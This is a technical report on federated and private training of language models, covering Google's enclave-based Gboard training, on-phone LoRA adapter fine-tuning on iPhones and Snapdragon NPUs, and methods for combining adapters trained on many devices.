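The rule against second looks is harder to apply to training, which takes thousands of rounds, because machines fail and programs have to restart. Google therefore ties each restart point to the last model released. If a program that releases a model every 10 rounds crashes in round 206, it may resume from round 200 or later. Starting any earlier would produce a second noisy version of an already released model, and anyone who compared the two could learn more than the guarantee allows.

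Moving the gradient computation to the server removes the limit that phones place on model size. Meta's enclaves only combined updates that phones had already computed, and Daly and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that such a design still leaves the heavy computation to the phones.

Google still calls the new design federated learning because the same paper redefined the term by how much control users have over their data, rather than by where the computation happens. The design doesn't meet the older definition, which requires data to stay on the phones. When an operator claims to use federated learning, a regulator can therefore no longer tell from the claim alone which machines do the training.

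### What Google has moved so far

Google began with statistics. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, March 2025) described a Gboard system that finds words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. It found 3,600 Indonesian words in two days, whereas the previous method took weeks. In the older method, each phone added its own noise, which gave a weak guarantee of ε = 10 per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. The new system gave a stronger guarantee, with an ε of about 1.1 per week.

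*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, October 2025) reported that Google was running Gemma 3 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, inside an enclave. The model sorted transcripts from the Recorder app on Pixel phones into topics, and the system released only noisy counts. This was inference, so it doesn't prove that Google can train such a model in an enclave, but the model is hundreds of times larger than any that Google trains on phones.

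Training followed in 2026. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google now trains production models for Gboard in enclaves. Google Research announced the system on 2 October. The paper compares the new system with the old one on a Japanese model, using 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones for each.

The old system took 38 days, and only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available during that time contributed. About 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. In the new system, 17.8 million phones uploaded their data in about six days, and the training used all of it. Encrypting and uploading text is a much smaller job than training, so owners rarely interrupt it.

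Collecting the data first also improves privacy, because the server can spread each phone's turns as far apart as possible. Previously it had to use whichever phones were awake. One English model was trained for 5,000 rounds on 11.8 million uploads, in groups of 6,500. About 1,800 rounds passed before any upload was reused, compared with 561 in the old system, and no phone's data was used more than three times, compared with eight. For the same privacy guarantee, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed 9.54.

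Google tested one of the new English models on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for the previous one, and its ρ was a third as large (0.215 against 0.641). Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected stayed about the same, so the benefit to users in this test was better privacy. Google was evaluating its own system and tried only one training configuration per model.

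Google moved training to the server partly to get past the size limit of phones, but the largest model it has reported training this way so far has 10 million parameters, which phones could already handle. The work ran on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2026 that much larger models may need enclaves with graphics processors and faster links between machines.

Still, the heavy computation already takes place in a data center wherever an operator uses this design. The phones supply text and almost no computing power, so a larger fleet adds almost nothing to the computation available for training. If such training grew large enough to matter under compute rules, it would need the concentrated hardware those rules were written for. Fourteen machines would be too few to attract regulators' attention.

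### Synthetic data instead of training on phones

Google has also found a way to do more of the training without user data. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, July 2025) describes how Google asks large language models to write text that resembles phone messages. One prompt tells the model to turn a web article into a chat, and another tells it to imagine messaging family. Google then pre-trains its small keyboard models on this text, which made next-word prediction 22.8% more accurate, in relative terms, than pre-training on ordinary web text.

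Most of that advantage disappeared once the models had also trained on users' phones, leaving accuracy only slightly higher. Xu and Zhang still consider private training on user data critical before launch. Synthetic text seems to replace some, but not all, of the training rounds on phones.

A second technique lets what people type influence a model too large for their phones to hold, without any phone computing its gradients. Google trains a small model on phones, with differential privacy, and uses it to help judge which synthetic examples look most like real typing. Those examples then count for more when Google fine-tunes the large model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. Xu and Zhang describe this as early exploration and give no figures for how much it helped, so it is hard to say how much information from people's typing reaches the large model.

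### How far Apple has followed

Apple has also moved some inference to protected servers. Its Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, runs language models there when a request is too demanding for the phone. Google and Meta have built similar services.

Apple's published designs for learning from users keep more of the work on the phone. The 2021 system that Apple used to tune its news and speech software worked that way, and *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), by Apple researchers, also starts from data held on each device. Neither shows whether Apple now also trains on user data in enclaves.

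### What an outside auditor can see

If a regulator asks what an ordinary federated system with secure aggregation has been training, the operator can hand over the training plans, the number of rounds, the cohort sizes and the model after each round. That should be enough to estimate the total computation.

The operator never sees any single phone's update, so it can't give one to an auditor. Without the individual updates, the auditor can't check what a particular phone contributed, tell whether some updates were hostile, or recompute the sums to confirm that the operator's records are accurate.

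Without the operator's help, an auditor sees only encrypted messages between phones and a server. The size of these messages gives a rough idea of how many numbers the phones are training, because each one takes up a fixed amount of space in a masked update. Someone with a phone in the fleet could also, with a lot of effort, inspect its software. Neither method shows what the server does with the sum of the updates.

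The enclave design is much easier to inspect because anyone can read the public log, even without a phone in the fleet, and check that a program adds the noise its operator promises. But the guarantee depends on the enclaves being secure, and researchers regularly find ways to extract secrets from them, for example by watching a program's memory use or timing.

Gascón and Raykova propose running secure aggregation inside the enclave, so that even a compromised enclave exposes only sums. Google plans to use this method for statistics about Android's safety features. It wouldn't work for the new Gboard training, because there the enclave has to read each person's text to compute the gradients.

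The log also omits details that a compute regulator would want. An operator may, without publishing them, load settings and other information into an approved program while it runs. A program could presumably load its model's starting weights this way, in which case the log wouldn't identify the model. The log lists the programs that are allowed to run, but not how often they ran or on how many machines.

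## Training a language-model adapter on one phone

While Google was moving training from phones to its servers, other researchers learned to train much larger models on a single phone. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained adapters for a model with 3 billion parameters on an iPhone 17 Pro. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, did the same for models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on two Android phones. These models have far more than the 10 to 20 million parameters that Google considered practical across a mixed fleet, but each study used only one or two expensive phones in a laboratory.

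On-phone adapter training has not reached the public. According to Geyko and colleagues, the language models that come with phones today don't learn from their owners. Every phone gets identical weights, and information about the owner reaches the model only when software copies past messages or notes into the prompt. Gboard's far smaller models do learn from users.

### One training step

SmolLM3-3B, the model in the iPhone study, has 36 blocks, each of which multiplies its input by several large weight matrices and passes the result to the next. Geyko and colleagues attached rank-8 adapters to two matrices in every block. Each training example was one record from a person's past, such as a product review and its star rating, along with up to four similar reviews by the same person.

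The phone first runs the example forward through all 36 blocks and computes the loss. In each block it multiplies by the fixed weights W, and by the adapter where there is one.

Then it works back from the last block to the first. To compute a block's gradients, it needs that block's intermediate results, called activations, which it discarded on the way forward to save memory. It therefore runs the block forward again, multiplying by W a second time.

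The phone also computes the input gradient, which is how the loss would change if the block's input changed. The previous block needs this to compute its own gradients. If the block computes Wx on the way forward, the input gradient is Wᵀ times the output gradient, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. That makes a third multiplication by the same weights. Finally, the phone computes the gradients of the adapter's small matrices and uses them to update the matrices.

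LoRA skips only the calculation of W's gradient, which is about a third of the arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues counted the remaining arithmetic for Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One pass through its fixed matrices takes 3.57 billion multiplications and as many additions per token, so three passes take about 21.4 billion FLOP.

The adapter accounts for little of the training time. Geyko and colleagues found that all the work on the adapter took 0.15 seconds of a 3.55-second step on a 250-token example. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 made the adapter four times as big but slowed training by only 8% to 10%.

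The number of blocks with adapters matters much more, because the backward pass can stop at the earliest block that has one. With adapters on only the last 18 blocks, training on 512-token examples took 0.6 times as long. In a test on a server, this smaller set of adapters kept 88% of the accuracy gain measured across all test questions, but only 64% of the gain averaged over users.

### Fitting the model into memory

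Fine-tuning all 3 billion weights at two bytes per number would take 24 gigabytes, not counting activations. The weights take 6 gigabytes, and each weight also needs a gradient and two running values that help set the size of its next update. The iPhone 17 Pro has 12 gigabytes of memory, and iOS terminates any app that exceeds its memory limit. Geyko and colleagues found that this limit was near 6 gigabytes, even though their app had special permission to use extra memory.

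LoRA removes nearly all the gradients and running values, since only the adapter needs them. Storing the base model's weights in four bits instead of 16 cuts their size to about a quarter. The activations still take memory, and they grow with the length of the example. Without further savings, training used 4.7 gigabytes on a 256-token example, and iOS terminated the app at 512 tokens. About 89% of the records in the study were longer than 512 tokens.

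With gradient checkpointing, the phone saves only the input to each block and recomputes the block's intermediate values during the backward pass. This cut memory use at 256 tokens from 4.7 to 2.4 gigabytes and allowed examples of up to 1,024 tokens, long enough for 92% of the records. It also slowed training by 15% to 23%.

A phone could instead save the input to every second or third block, but it would then have to recompute several blocks at once. Geyko and colleagues measured peak memory at 1,024 tokens and fitted this formula:

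memory = 8.1 MB × (36 / K) + 282 MB × K + 3.61 GB

Here K is the number of blocks between saved inputs. The first term covers the saved inputs, and the second covers the activations of the blocks being recomputed. The total is 4.2 gigabytes with K = 1, 5.4 with K = 6, and 6.2 with K = 9, which is over the limit. iOS terminated every run with K at 9 or more. Saving every input used the least memory on this phone and was as fast as any alternative that fit, although saving less often is usually good advice on servers.

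Larger models quickly reach the memory limit. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, used 5.6 gigabytes when training on examples of up to 256 tokens, and iOS terminated it at 512 tokens. Only 0.3% of the records fit within 256 tokens, so the phone had almost no data it could use to train the model.

Phones give background work a smaller share of memory, so Apple researchers Song and Tang (2025) tried to use far less of it. In *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, they kept the compressed weights and saved activations in the phone's storage and loaded them one block at a time. On an iPhone 15 Pro Max, a 3-billion-parameter model needed 662 megabytes and a 4-billion-parameter model about 1 gigabyte. But a 256-token step took 18 seconds for the smaller model and 29 for the larger, or about 14 and 9 tokens per second. Decompressing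 the weights took roughly a third or more of each forward pass. They ran single steps on the phone and used only a server to test how well the models learned.

They also tested a method that avoids the backward pass. It makes small random changes to the adapter, runs the model forward twice and checks which way the loss moved. This uses slightly less memory and each step is faster, but even after 100,000 steps the models did worse than after 1,000 steps of ordinary training. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness on a movie-tagging test, where this method never got above 38% accuracy while ordinary training on a phone reached 58% to 61%.

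### Reading compressed weights backwards

Storing weights in four bits causes a problem that doesn't come up in inference. Each weight becomes a small whole number, and a group of 64 neighbouring weights shares one scale that turns the whole numbers back into real values. (The format also has an offset for each group, which this explanation leaves out.)

In the forward pass, the phone multiplies each weight in a group by its input and adds up the products, so it can apply the group's scale once at the end. For example, if a group has the whole numbers 2, 5 and 1 and a scale of 0.1, and the inputs are 3, 1 and 4, the phone computes 2×3 + 5×1 + 1×4 = 15 and multiplies by 0.1 to get 1.5.

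Computing the input gradient uses the same matrix, transposed. Each result needs one weight from each of many groups, and every group has its own scale, so the phone can't apply a single scale at the end. It can instead multiply each incoming gradient by the group's scale first and reuse the product for all 64 weights in the group. This takes no more arithmetic, but the phone has to read the packed weights in a different order, which requires a separate GPU program, called a kernel.

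Geyko and colleagues trained in MLX, Apple's software framework for its own chips. By their count of the arithmetic, the backward pass should have taken twice as long as the forward pass, but it took 3.5 to 4.2 times as long on examples of 250 tokens or more. MLX contained a fast kernel for the backward pass, but the program never called it, so training used a slower, general-purpose kernel. The fast kernel also had errors that made it read the wrong memory.

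They repaired the fast kernel and trained the same adapter with each version. Training time fell from 2.55 hours to 1.74 with the repaired kernel, and energy use fell by a third. The loss followed nearly the same path in both runs. Apple's framework now uses the repaired kernel by default.

In August 2026 Geyko and colleagues inspected the source code of ten other programs that run AI models. Only one, ExecuTorch, had a fast kernel for the backward pass, which its developers had added a month earlier. Six of the others couldn't compute gradients through compressed weights at all, and three unpacked the weights first. Unpacking them on the iPhone made the backward pass 12% to 44% slower than with the repaired kernel and used more than a gigabyte of extra memory.

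One software fix increased this iPhone's training speed by nearly half, so an estimate of how fast phones can train may go out of date even if the hardware doesn't change.

### Heat and battery

Training an adapter can take hours, whereas a phone answers a question in seconds and then cools down. The iPhone started training at 166 tokens per second and lost about half of that speed as it heated up, with half of the loss coming in the first six minutes. After a little over half an hour, it settled at 83 to 89 tokens per second for the rest of the run.

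Geyko and colleagues tried to avoid this by pausing training for one or three seconds after every step or two minutes after every ten. Every schedule completed less training per hour than running without pauses. The phone was already using as much power as its case could shed as heat, and a chip generally uses more energy per operation at higher speeds.

Short jobs avoid most of the slowdown. A phone left idle recovered 95% of its lost speed in about six minutes, so a federated round that needs only a few minutes of training from each phone would run closer to the starting speed.

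Over complete runs, time and energy depended almost entirely on the number of tokens, at about 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules each. The phone went through each person's history three times, and the token counts include all three passes:

| History | Training tokens | Hours plugged in | Hours on battery | Battery used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 records | 0.64 million | 1.9 | 1.7 | 47% |
| 550 records | 1.11 million | 3.5 | 3.1 | 80% |
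| 987 records | 2.35 million | 7.2 | Shut down after 3.6, with 55% of steps done | 93% |

A full charge is enough for about 1.3 million training tokens, so an overnight job has to run on a charger. Charging made training 5% to 10% slower. These figures come from one phone, and Geyko and colleagues caution that their findings about scheduling apply to iOS.

### Training on the NPU

The iPhone study used the phone's graphics processor (GPU). Most phone makers put their strongest AI hardware in the neural processing unit (NPU), but NPU software usually supports only forward multiplication. Zheng and colleagues found a way to do all three multiplications by the fixed weights on the NPU of Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips. The rest of the training, including the adapter, runs on the phone's ordinary processor (CPU).

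The NPU's matrix engine multiplies two matrices, normally one of weights and one of activations. To compute the input gradient, Zheng and colleagues swapped the inputs, putting the weights in the activation slot. The weights unpacked for the forward pass already have the layout that slot requires, so the engine can multiply by Wᵀ without a second copy of the model.

The NPU also returns its results as 16-bit numbers, which can't go above 65,504 and round very small values to zero. Because gradients vary a great deal in size, the program multiplies each row of them by a power of two that brings its largest value near 4,096, then reverses the scaling after the NPU finishes. If a partial result still gets close to the maximum, the program repeats that row with a smaller multiplier.

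Compressed weights that are accurate enough for inference may not be accurate enough for training. Zheng and colleagues compared gradients computed through compressed versions of Qwen3.5-4B with gradients computed at high precision. With 4-bit weights, the error was 98% as large as the true gradient, which made the result almost useless. With 8-bit weights, it was 19%. Most of the error came from the model's recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from one token to the next, so a small error affects everything that follows. Keeping those layers in 16 bits and the rest in 8 reduced the error to 10%. The iPhone study trained successfully through 4-bit weights, but its model, SmolLM3, has no recurrent layers, and the two studies used different 4-bit formats.

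The main test imitated a nightly update, training on 882 examples that the phone itself had labelled, about 1.5 million tokens in total. It took about eight hours on each phone, a OnePlus 13T and a OnePlus 15, at roughly 50 tokens per second. At 21.4 billion FLOP per token, the whole job averaged about 1.1 trillion FLOP per second, less than a tenth of the 13 to 17 trillion that the newer NPU reached on individual multiplications.

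Both phones had an external cooler attached for these runs. Without one, the OnePlus 15 reached what Android classes as severe heat after about 18 minutes. Zheng and colleagues then made the program pause whenever the phone got too warm. It paused 81 times in about three hours and averaged 27 tokens per second. At that speed the nightly job would take about 15 hours, much longer than most people sleep.

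On the same batch, a step took 62 seconds with the NPU and 251 seconds with a carefully optimised CPU-only program. Energy use, measured on the OnePlus 15, fell from 0.71 to 0.23 joules per token. The lower figure is still more than five times what Geyko and colleagues measured on the iPhone's GPU. The Snapdragon test used a larger model and larger adapters, and the phone's CPU still had a lot of work to do after the NPU took over the fixed weights. It is unclear from the two studies whether an NPU or a GPU is better for training, because nobody ran the same job on both with each at its best.

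The quality of the adapters is easier to judge. For the movie-tagging test, Zheng and colleagues trained three models on a public set of 3,820 records, once on a phone and twice on a high-end desktop graphics card:

| Model | Accuracy before training | Trained on the phone | Trained on the graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% and 58.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.9% | 57.5% | 58.2% and 57.7% |
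| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.2% | 61.1% | 61.3% and 61.1% |

The phone's results differed from the graphics card's by about as much as the card's two runs differed from each other. In the nightly test, the phone-trained adapter answered 58.9% of the next day's questions correctly, and a version trained on a graphics card answered 61.7%. The test had only 175 questions, so that gap could be due to chance.

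*Apple Neural Engine* (2026) reports that Apple's official tool for updating models on a device is limited and runs the backward pass on parts of the chip other than the Neural Engine, Apple's NPU. The Neural Engine has no backward operation, so the study built a complete training loop from the NPU's existing operations. The same network scored 0.908 on Apple's M1 chip and 0.907 on its M5, but these chips are for computers and tablets, not phones.

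### Slower software and company claims

Results like these depend on software that researchers wrote for particular chips. *MobileFineTuner* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a more general, free program that runs on ordinary Android phones but doesn't yet use the GPU or NPU. It reached nearly the same accuracy as standard software on a server, but training was slow. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on one set of exam questions took 143 hours and 438 kilojoules on a phone with the same chip as the OnePlus 15. That is nearly eight times the energy an iPhone 17 Pro's battery holds. A model half that size took 26 hours.

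Geng and colleagues also ran one of the few trials with real users. For three months, 28 students wore smartwatches that recorded their sleep, steps and heart rate. At night, each student's phone trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about that student's records. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then graded the answers from 0 to 5 and rated the trained models above the original in all five categories of question. But GPT-5.5 had also written the templates for the training answers, so its grades may partly reflect how closely the answers matched its own style. The trial is better evidence that people's own phones can run nightly training than that the training improved the answers.

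Tether, a cryptocurrency company that also develops AI software, has made the boldest claims. Its *LoRA Fine-Tuning BitNet b1.58 LLMs on Heterogeneous Edge GPUs via QVAC Fabric* (2026) describes training adapters for BitNet, a Microsoft design in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Training an adapter for a 1-billion-parameter model on about 18,000 tokens of medical questions took 1 hour 18 minutes on a Samsung Galaxy S25 and 1 hour 45 minutes on an iPhone 16. Both phones processed only 3 to 4 tokens of actual text per second. Tether also reports training a 13-billion-parameter model on the iPhone 16. The post gives training times and memory use, but not how well the adapters performed.

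Zheng and colleagues tested a version of Tether's trainer on their own two phones, using an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model instead of BitNet. The trainer ran at 4 to 5 tokens per second, compared with 65 to 73 for their NPU system, and all four attempts on the older phone ended in a GPU failure. On one of Tether's published configurations, however, the trainer ran faster than Tether had reported. Tether's timings therefore seem credible, but the trainer looks too slow for long histories. Tether (2026) nevertheless said in its press release that its savings make federated learning "achievable and realistic in the near future".

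### What iOS allows

An iPhone app can't simply train overnight in the background. According to Apple's *BGProcessingTask* documentation, long background jobs can run for minutes, and the system may interrupt them. When Geyko and colleagues tried background training, their app lost access to the GPU within seconds of leaving the screen.

Apple's *BGContinuedProcessingTask* documentation describes another kind of job, which starts while the app is open and may continue after the owner switches away. The phone shows the job's progress and lets the owner cancel the job, and iOS can end it abruptly if resources run short. Apple offers GPU access for such jobs only on some devices, and iOS reported it as unavailable on the study's iPhone 17 Pro. Training on the GPU therefore had to run in an open app with the screen on.

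These rules apply to app developers. Apple could presumably exempt its own software and train on many iPhones overnight, which an outside developer could not do. Geyko and colleagues recommend that operating systems let training run while a phone is charging with its screen off, the way phones already back up photos.

Android lets apps keep long jobs running in the background. Zheng and colleagues ran most of their jobs with the screen off. Their program saved its progress after each update to the adapter, so it could stop when the owner needed the phone and resume later. But they ran it inside a Linux environment on the phone, not as an ordinary app that people could install.

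### What the owner gains

Geyko and colleagues measured the benefit on LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict a person's choices from that person's history. They first trained a task adapter on a server, using records from many people, to teach the model the task, such as tagging films. They then trained a per-user adapter on one person's records to teach the model that person's habits.

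The per-user adapter helped a lot on one task, predicting a person's film tags. Accuracy rose from 36.1% to 48.8% with training on a server, and from 36.6% to 48.6% with training on the phone. The phone and server adapters disagreed on 7.8% of predictions but were about equally accurate overall. To check that the gain came from learning about the person, Geyko and colleagues also gave each user an adapter trained on somebody else's history, which added only 1.2 points.

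Most people gained less than those averages suggest. The 12-point gain is an average over all test questions, and people with long histories supplied more of them. Averaged over people instead, the gain on the phone was 2.7 points. The eight people with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while those with fewer gained 0 to 4. On the other two tasks with many questions per person, sorting news articles and writing headlines, the gain was under one point.

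The typical person in the film test had a short history of 36 records, and training on it took the phone about three minutes.

The task adapter gave larger and more consistent improvements. Without any of the user's records in the prompt, it beat the original model given those records on six of seven tasks, by 3 to 19 points. Adding the records to the prompt as well improved all seven. But teaching a model a task requires varied examples from many people, and no single phone has them. Geyko and colleagues could train the task adapters on a server because the benchmark's records are public. If the examples have to stay on people's phones, an operator needs a way to combine adapters trained separately on many phones.

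## Combining adapters trained on many devices

The simplest way to combine adapters is federated averaging, the weighted average that Google uses for its small keyboard models. It is less reliable for adapters because an adapter changes a weight matrix through the product of two small matrices, B and A, and averaging the two matrices separately doesn't average their product. Researchers have proposed many fixes, but few tests have involved real phones. Most have used simulated clients, which are copies of a training program that run on a server, each with its own slice of a public dataset.

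### Why separate averages go wrong

For example, suppose two phones each train a rank-1 adapter for a weight matrix with two inputs and two outputs, so B is a column of two numbers and A is a row of two numbers. Phone 1 finishes with B₁ = (1, 0) and A₁ = (1, 0), and phone 2 finishes with B₂ = (0, 1) and A₂ = (0, 1).

| | First row of the matrix | Second row of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Phone 1's change, B₁A₁ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
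| Phone 2's change, B₂A₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Average of the two changes | ½, 0 | 0, ½ |
| Average B times average A | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |

Phone 1 has learned to raise the first output when the first input is large, and phone 2 has learned the same for the second output and input. The correct average is half the identity matrix, which has rank 2 and does both at half strength. But averaging A and B separately gives (½, ½) for each, and their product has ¼ in every cell. With that adapter, the first input raises both outputs equally, which neither phone learned. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the correct average gives ½ and −½, while the adapter built from the separate averages gives zero for both.

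Multiplying out the averages shows where the error comes from:

(B₁ + B₂)/2 × (A₁ + A₂)/2 = (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)/4

The first two terms are the changes the phones learned, at half the strength they should have. The last two pair one phone's B with the other phone's A, combinations that no phone trained. With ten phones, there are 10 learned terms and 90 mixed ones.

The example exaggerates the problem, because real phones start each round from the same adapter. Suppose phone i changes the shared B by bᵢ and the shared A by aᵢ. The error is the gap between the average of the products bᵢaᵢ and the product of the averages of bᵢ and aᵢ. After a few training steps on similar data, these products are tiny because each multiplies two small changes. If every phone's changes double in size, the error quadruples. Plain averaging can therefore work well in one test and fail in another, depending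 on how long the phones train between uploads and how much their data differs.

### Repairs and what they cost

FFA-LoRA gives every phone the same A and trains only B. The average of B₁A and B₂A is then exactly the average B times A, so the error disappears, and each phone uploads half as much. But A determines which patterns in the input the adapter can respond to, and FFA-LoRA leaves it at its random starting values. In the example, if the server fixes A at (1, 0), no phone can learn anything about the second input. RoLoRA, a variation, trains B in one round and A in the next. Averaging is still exact, but Yan, Hua and colleagues (2026) argue in *FedMomentum* that alternating makes training zigzag.

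FLoRA keeps both matrices trainable and stacks the adapters. The server divides each B matrix by the number of phones and places the results side by side, then places the A matrices on top of one another. Multiplying the two stacks gives the correct average. The phones add the result to their base model and start the next round with a fresh adapter. According to Yan and colleagues, starting fresh discards useful structure that the old adapter had built up.

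The stack also grows with the cohort. A rank-8 adapter for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix is 128 times smaller than the matrix, so with 128 phones the stack is as large as the matrix. Google's cohorts for keyboard models have 6,500 phones. FedEx-LoRA averages B and A separately and then sends the phones a correction that is as large as the full weight matrix at any cohort size.

In Yan and colleagues' FedMomentum method, the server multiplies each phone's B by its A and averages the products. It then uses singular value decomposition to break the average into rank-1 pieces ordered by size. The largest pieces, as many as the adapter's rank allows, become the new B and A. The server puts the next largest into a correction that the phones add to their base model, and drops the rest.

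In the two-phone example, the correct average consists of two pieces of equal size. A rank-1 adapter can hold only one of them, so the other phone's change has to go into the correction. Yan and colleagues found much more overlap in real updates. The number of large pieces was close to the adapter's rank, and the corrections shrank as training went on.

How the server divided each piece between B and A mattered a lot. Splitting its size evenly gave 34.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while putting all of it into B gave 21.6%. Leaving out the correction gave 32.5%.

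Methods that change the base model are hard to use on a phone that stores the model's weights in four bits, because rounding would erase most small corrections to them. The phone would probably have to store the corrections separately, which takes memory.

Some of these repairs also conflict with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of what the phones send. Keeping A fixed is compatible because the server needs only the sum of the B matrices, but stacking requires each phone's matrices separately. FedMomentum needs the sum of the products, so each phone would have to multiply its own B and A and upload a matrix 128 times as large as the adapter. An enclave could do these calculations privately, but privacy would then depend on the enclave being secure.

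### How much the repairs help

Yan and colleagues tested the methods on Meta's Llama 2 7B. They simulated ten clients by splitting public datasets unevenly among them. In each round, every client trained for ten steps with 16 examples per step. Training lasted 50 rounds for maths, 20 for commonsense questions and 30 for coding.

| Method | GSM8K maths problems | Average of eight commonsense tests | Average of two coding tests |
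|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 13.9% | 67.1% | 17.8% |
| Plain averaging of B and A | 10.7% | 67.9% | 19.6% |
| Fixed A (FFA-LoRA) | 25.4% | 67.5% | 20.3% |
| Alternating B and A (RoLoRA) | 27.3% | 65.6% | 19.3% |
| Stacking (FLoRA) | 29.1% | 63.6% | 18.2% |
| Full-size correction (FedEx-LoRA) | 26.2% | 66.2% | 20.2% |
| Averaging and refactoring (FedMomentum) | 34.2% | 69.0% | 21.3% |

On maths, plain averaging left the model worse than before training, and every repair more than doubled its score. On the commonsense tests, plain averaging beat all four older repairs, and stacking was worse than no training. Averaging the adapters exactly is evidently not enough if the repair makes training worse in some other way.

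FedMomentum had the highest average on all three kinds of task, but its designers ran the comparison, and some of the leads are small. On HumanEval, one of the two coding tests, FedMomentum solved one more of the 164 problems than the next best method.

### Phones with different ranks

If an operator uses rank 8 on new phones and rank 4 on old ones, the server can pad the smaller matrices with zeros before averaging. But if half the phones use rank 4, the zeros halve the last four columns of B and the last four rows of A, so that part of the adapter keeps only a quarter of its strength. Stacking avoids this loss but makes the download larger.

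Lowering an adapter's rank may not speed up training enough to justify the trouble, since a phone spends most of its training time on the base model whatever the rank.

### Uneven data and client drift

People write about different things, in different languages and styles, so the adapter that best fits one phone's data may fit another's badly. Each local training step moves a phone's copy of the adapter towards the best fit for that phone's data. This effect, called client drift, would happen even if the server averaged the copies perfectly.

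Suppose two phones train a single weight, w. Phone 1's loss is 2(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and phone 2's is ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. The total loss is lowest at 0.6, nearer to phone 1's best value because phone 1's loss rises more steeply. Each phone moves w by 0.1 times its gradient at every step, and the server averages the two results at the end of each round. After enough rounds, the shared weight settles at a value that depends on the number of local steps:

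| Local steps per round | Value at which the shared weight settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.00 |

With one step per round, phone 1's steeper loss produces a larger step, and the average converges to the value that minimizes the total loss. With 50 steps, each phone reaches its own best value before uploading, so the server averages 1 and −1 and gets 0, where the total loss is 2.5 instead of 1.6. Further rounds don't help because each phone returns to its own best value every time.

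Rounds of a single step are impractical, but operators can reduce drift by having phones take smaller steps, which also slows training. They can also use FedProx, which adds a penalty to each phone's loss for moving away from the shared adapter.

*FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026) derives an upper limit on the average size of the gradient during training with its method. The limit rises with the number of passes that clients make over their data between uploads, which is consistent with drift but can't show how much drift happens in practice.

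### Sharing only the value adapters

Khazaei and colleagues looked for the part of the adapter that is least harmed by differences between clients. In a language model, attention determines how much each earlier word matters. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the other tokens' keys to get weights, then adds up the values using those weights. Engineers usually attach LoRA adapters to the matrices that produce the queries and the values.

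An attention layer's output is proportional to its values, so if the attention weights stay the same, averaging several changes to the value matrix also averages their effects on the output. Queries affect the output through the attention scores, and a small change in the scores can shift most of the weight from one word to another. Averaging query changes from dissimilar clients can therefore produce an attention pattern that suits none of them.

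In a test with RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, adapters on the value matrices alone needed 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer rounds to reach a target accuracy than adapters on the query matrices alone. FedLoVA therefore trains both kinds of adapter on each client but uploads only the value adapters, which halves the traffic per round.

The main tests used three simulated clients. On five language-understanding tests, FedLoVA averaged 88.1%, compared with 87.7% for plain averaging of all the adapters, but on most of the five its lead was smaller than the variation between runs. On a test with one client each for English, German and Chinese reviews, FedLoVA scored 70.2% and plain averaging 68.9%. FedLoVA also had the highest accuracy in smaller tests with 10 and 50 clients.

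The saving in traffic is clearer. FedLoVA needed 2.0 to 3.3 times less traffic than plain averaging to reach the same accuracy. The headline figure of up to 7.8 times less comes from a single test against a version that Khazaei and colleagues built to share only the query adapters. Smaller uploads don't always save traffic. On a movie-review test, fixing A halved each upload but more than doubled the total traffic, because training needed over four times as many rounds.

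In FedLoVA, the server still averages the value adapters' B and A matrices separately, so the averaging error remains. Because the query adapters never leave the phones, an operator that wanted one improved model to use elsewhere would get only part of it.

### A benchmark on real devices

Simulated clients don't run out of memory, overheat or wait for slower phones. In *EdgeFlowerTune*, Geng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared federated methods on four real Android phones and a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer board. The phones were an iQOO 15, a new model with 16 gigabytes of memory, and three older Huawei models with 6 to 8 gigabytes. The researchers left out iPhones because iOS limits background jobs.

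The benchmark had 100 clients, 20 for each type of device, and each round used 10 clients chosen at random. The devices were real, but several clients probably ran on each one. The training data came from public question sets, divided into shards of roughly equal size. Most examples had 64 tokens or fewer, far shorter than the typical personal record in the iPhone study.

The table shows accuracy on four of the seven question sets for Qwen2.5-0.5B, an Alibaba model with half a billion parameters. In split training, a server holds most of the model.

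| Method | BoolQ | SocialIQA | ARC-Easy | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2% | 56.0% | 71.1% | 58.2% |
| Each client alone | 72.0% | 59.3% | 74.5% | 63.9% |
| Plain averaging | 77.7% | 66.6% | 78.6% | 64.8% |
| FedProx | 78.2% | 67.4% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| Mixed ranks (8 and 4) | 76.7% | 66.1% | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| Split training | 76.8% | 66.4% | 77.0% | 65.2% |
| One machine with all the data | 80.2% | 68.1% | 79.5% | 85.8% |

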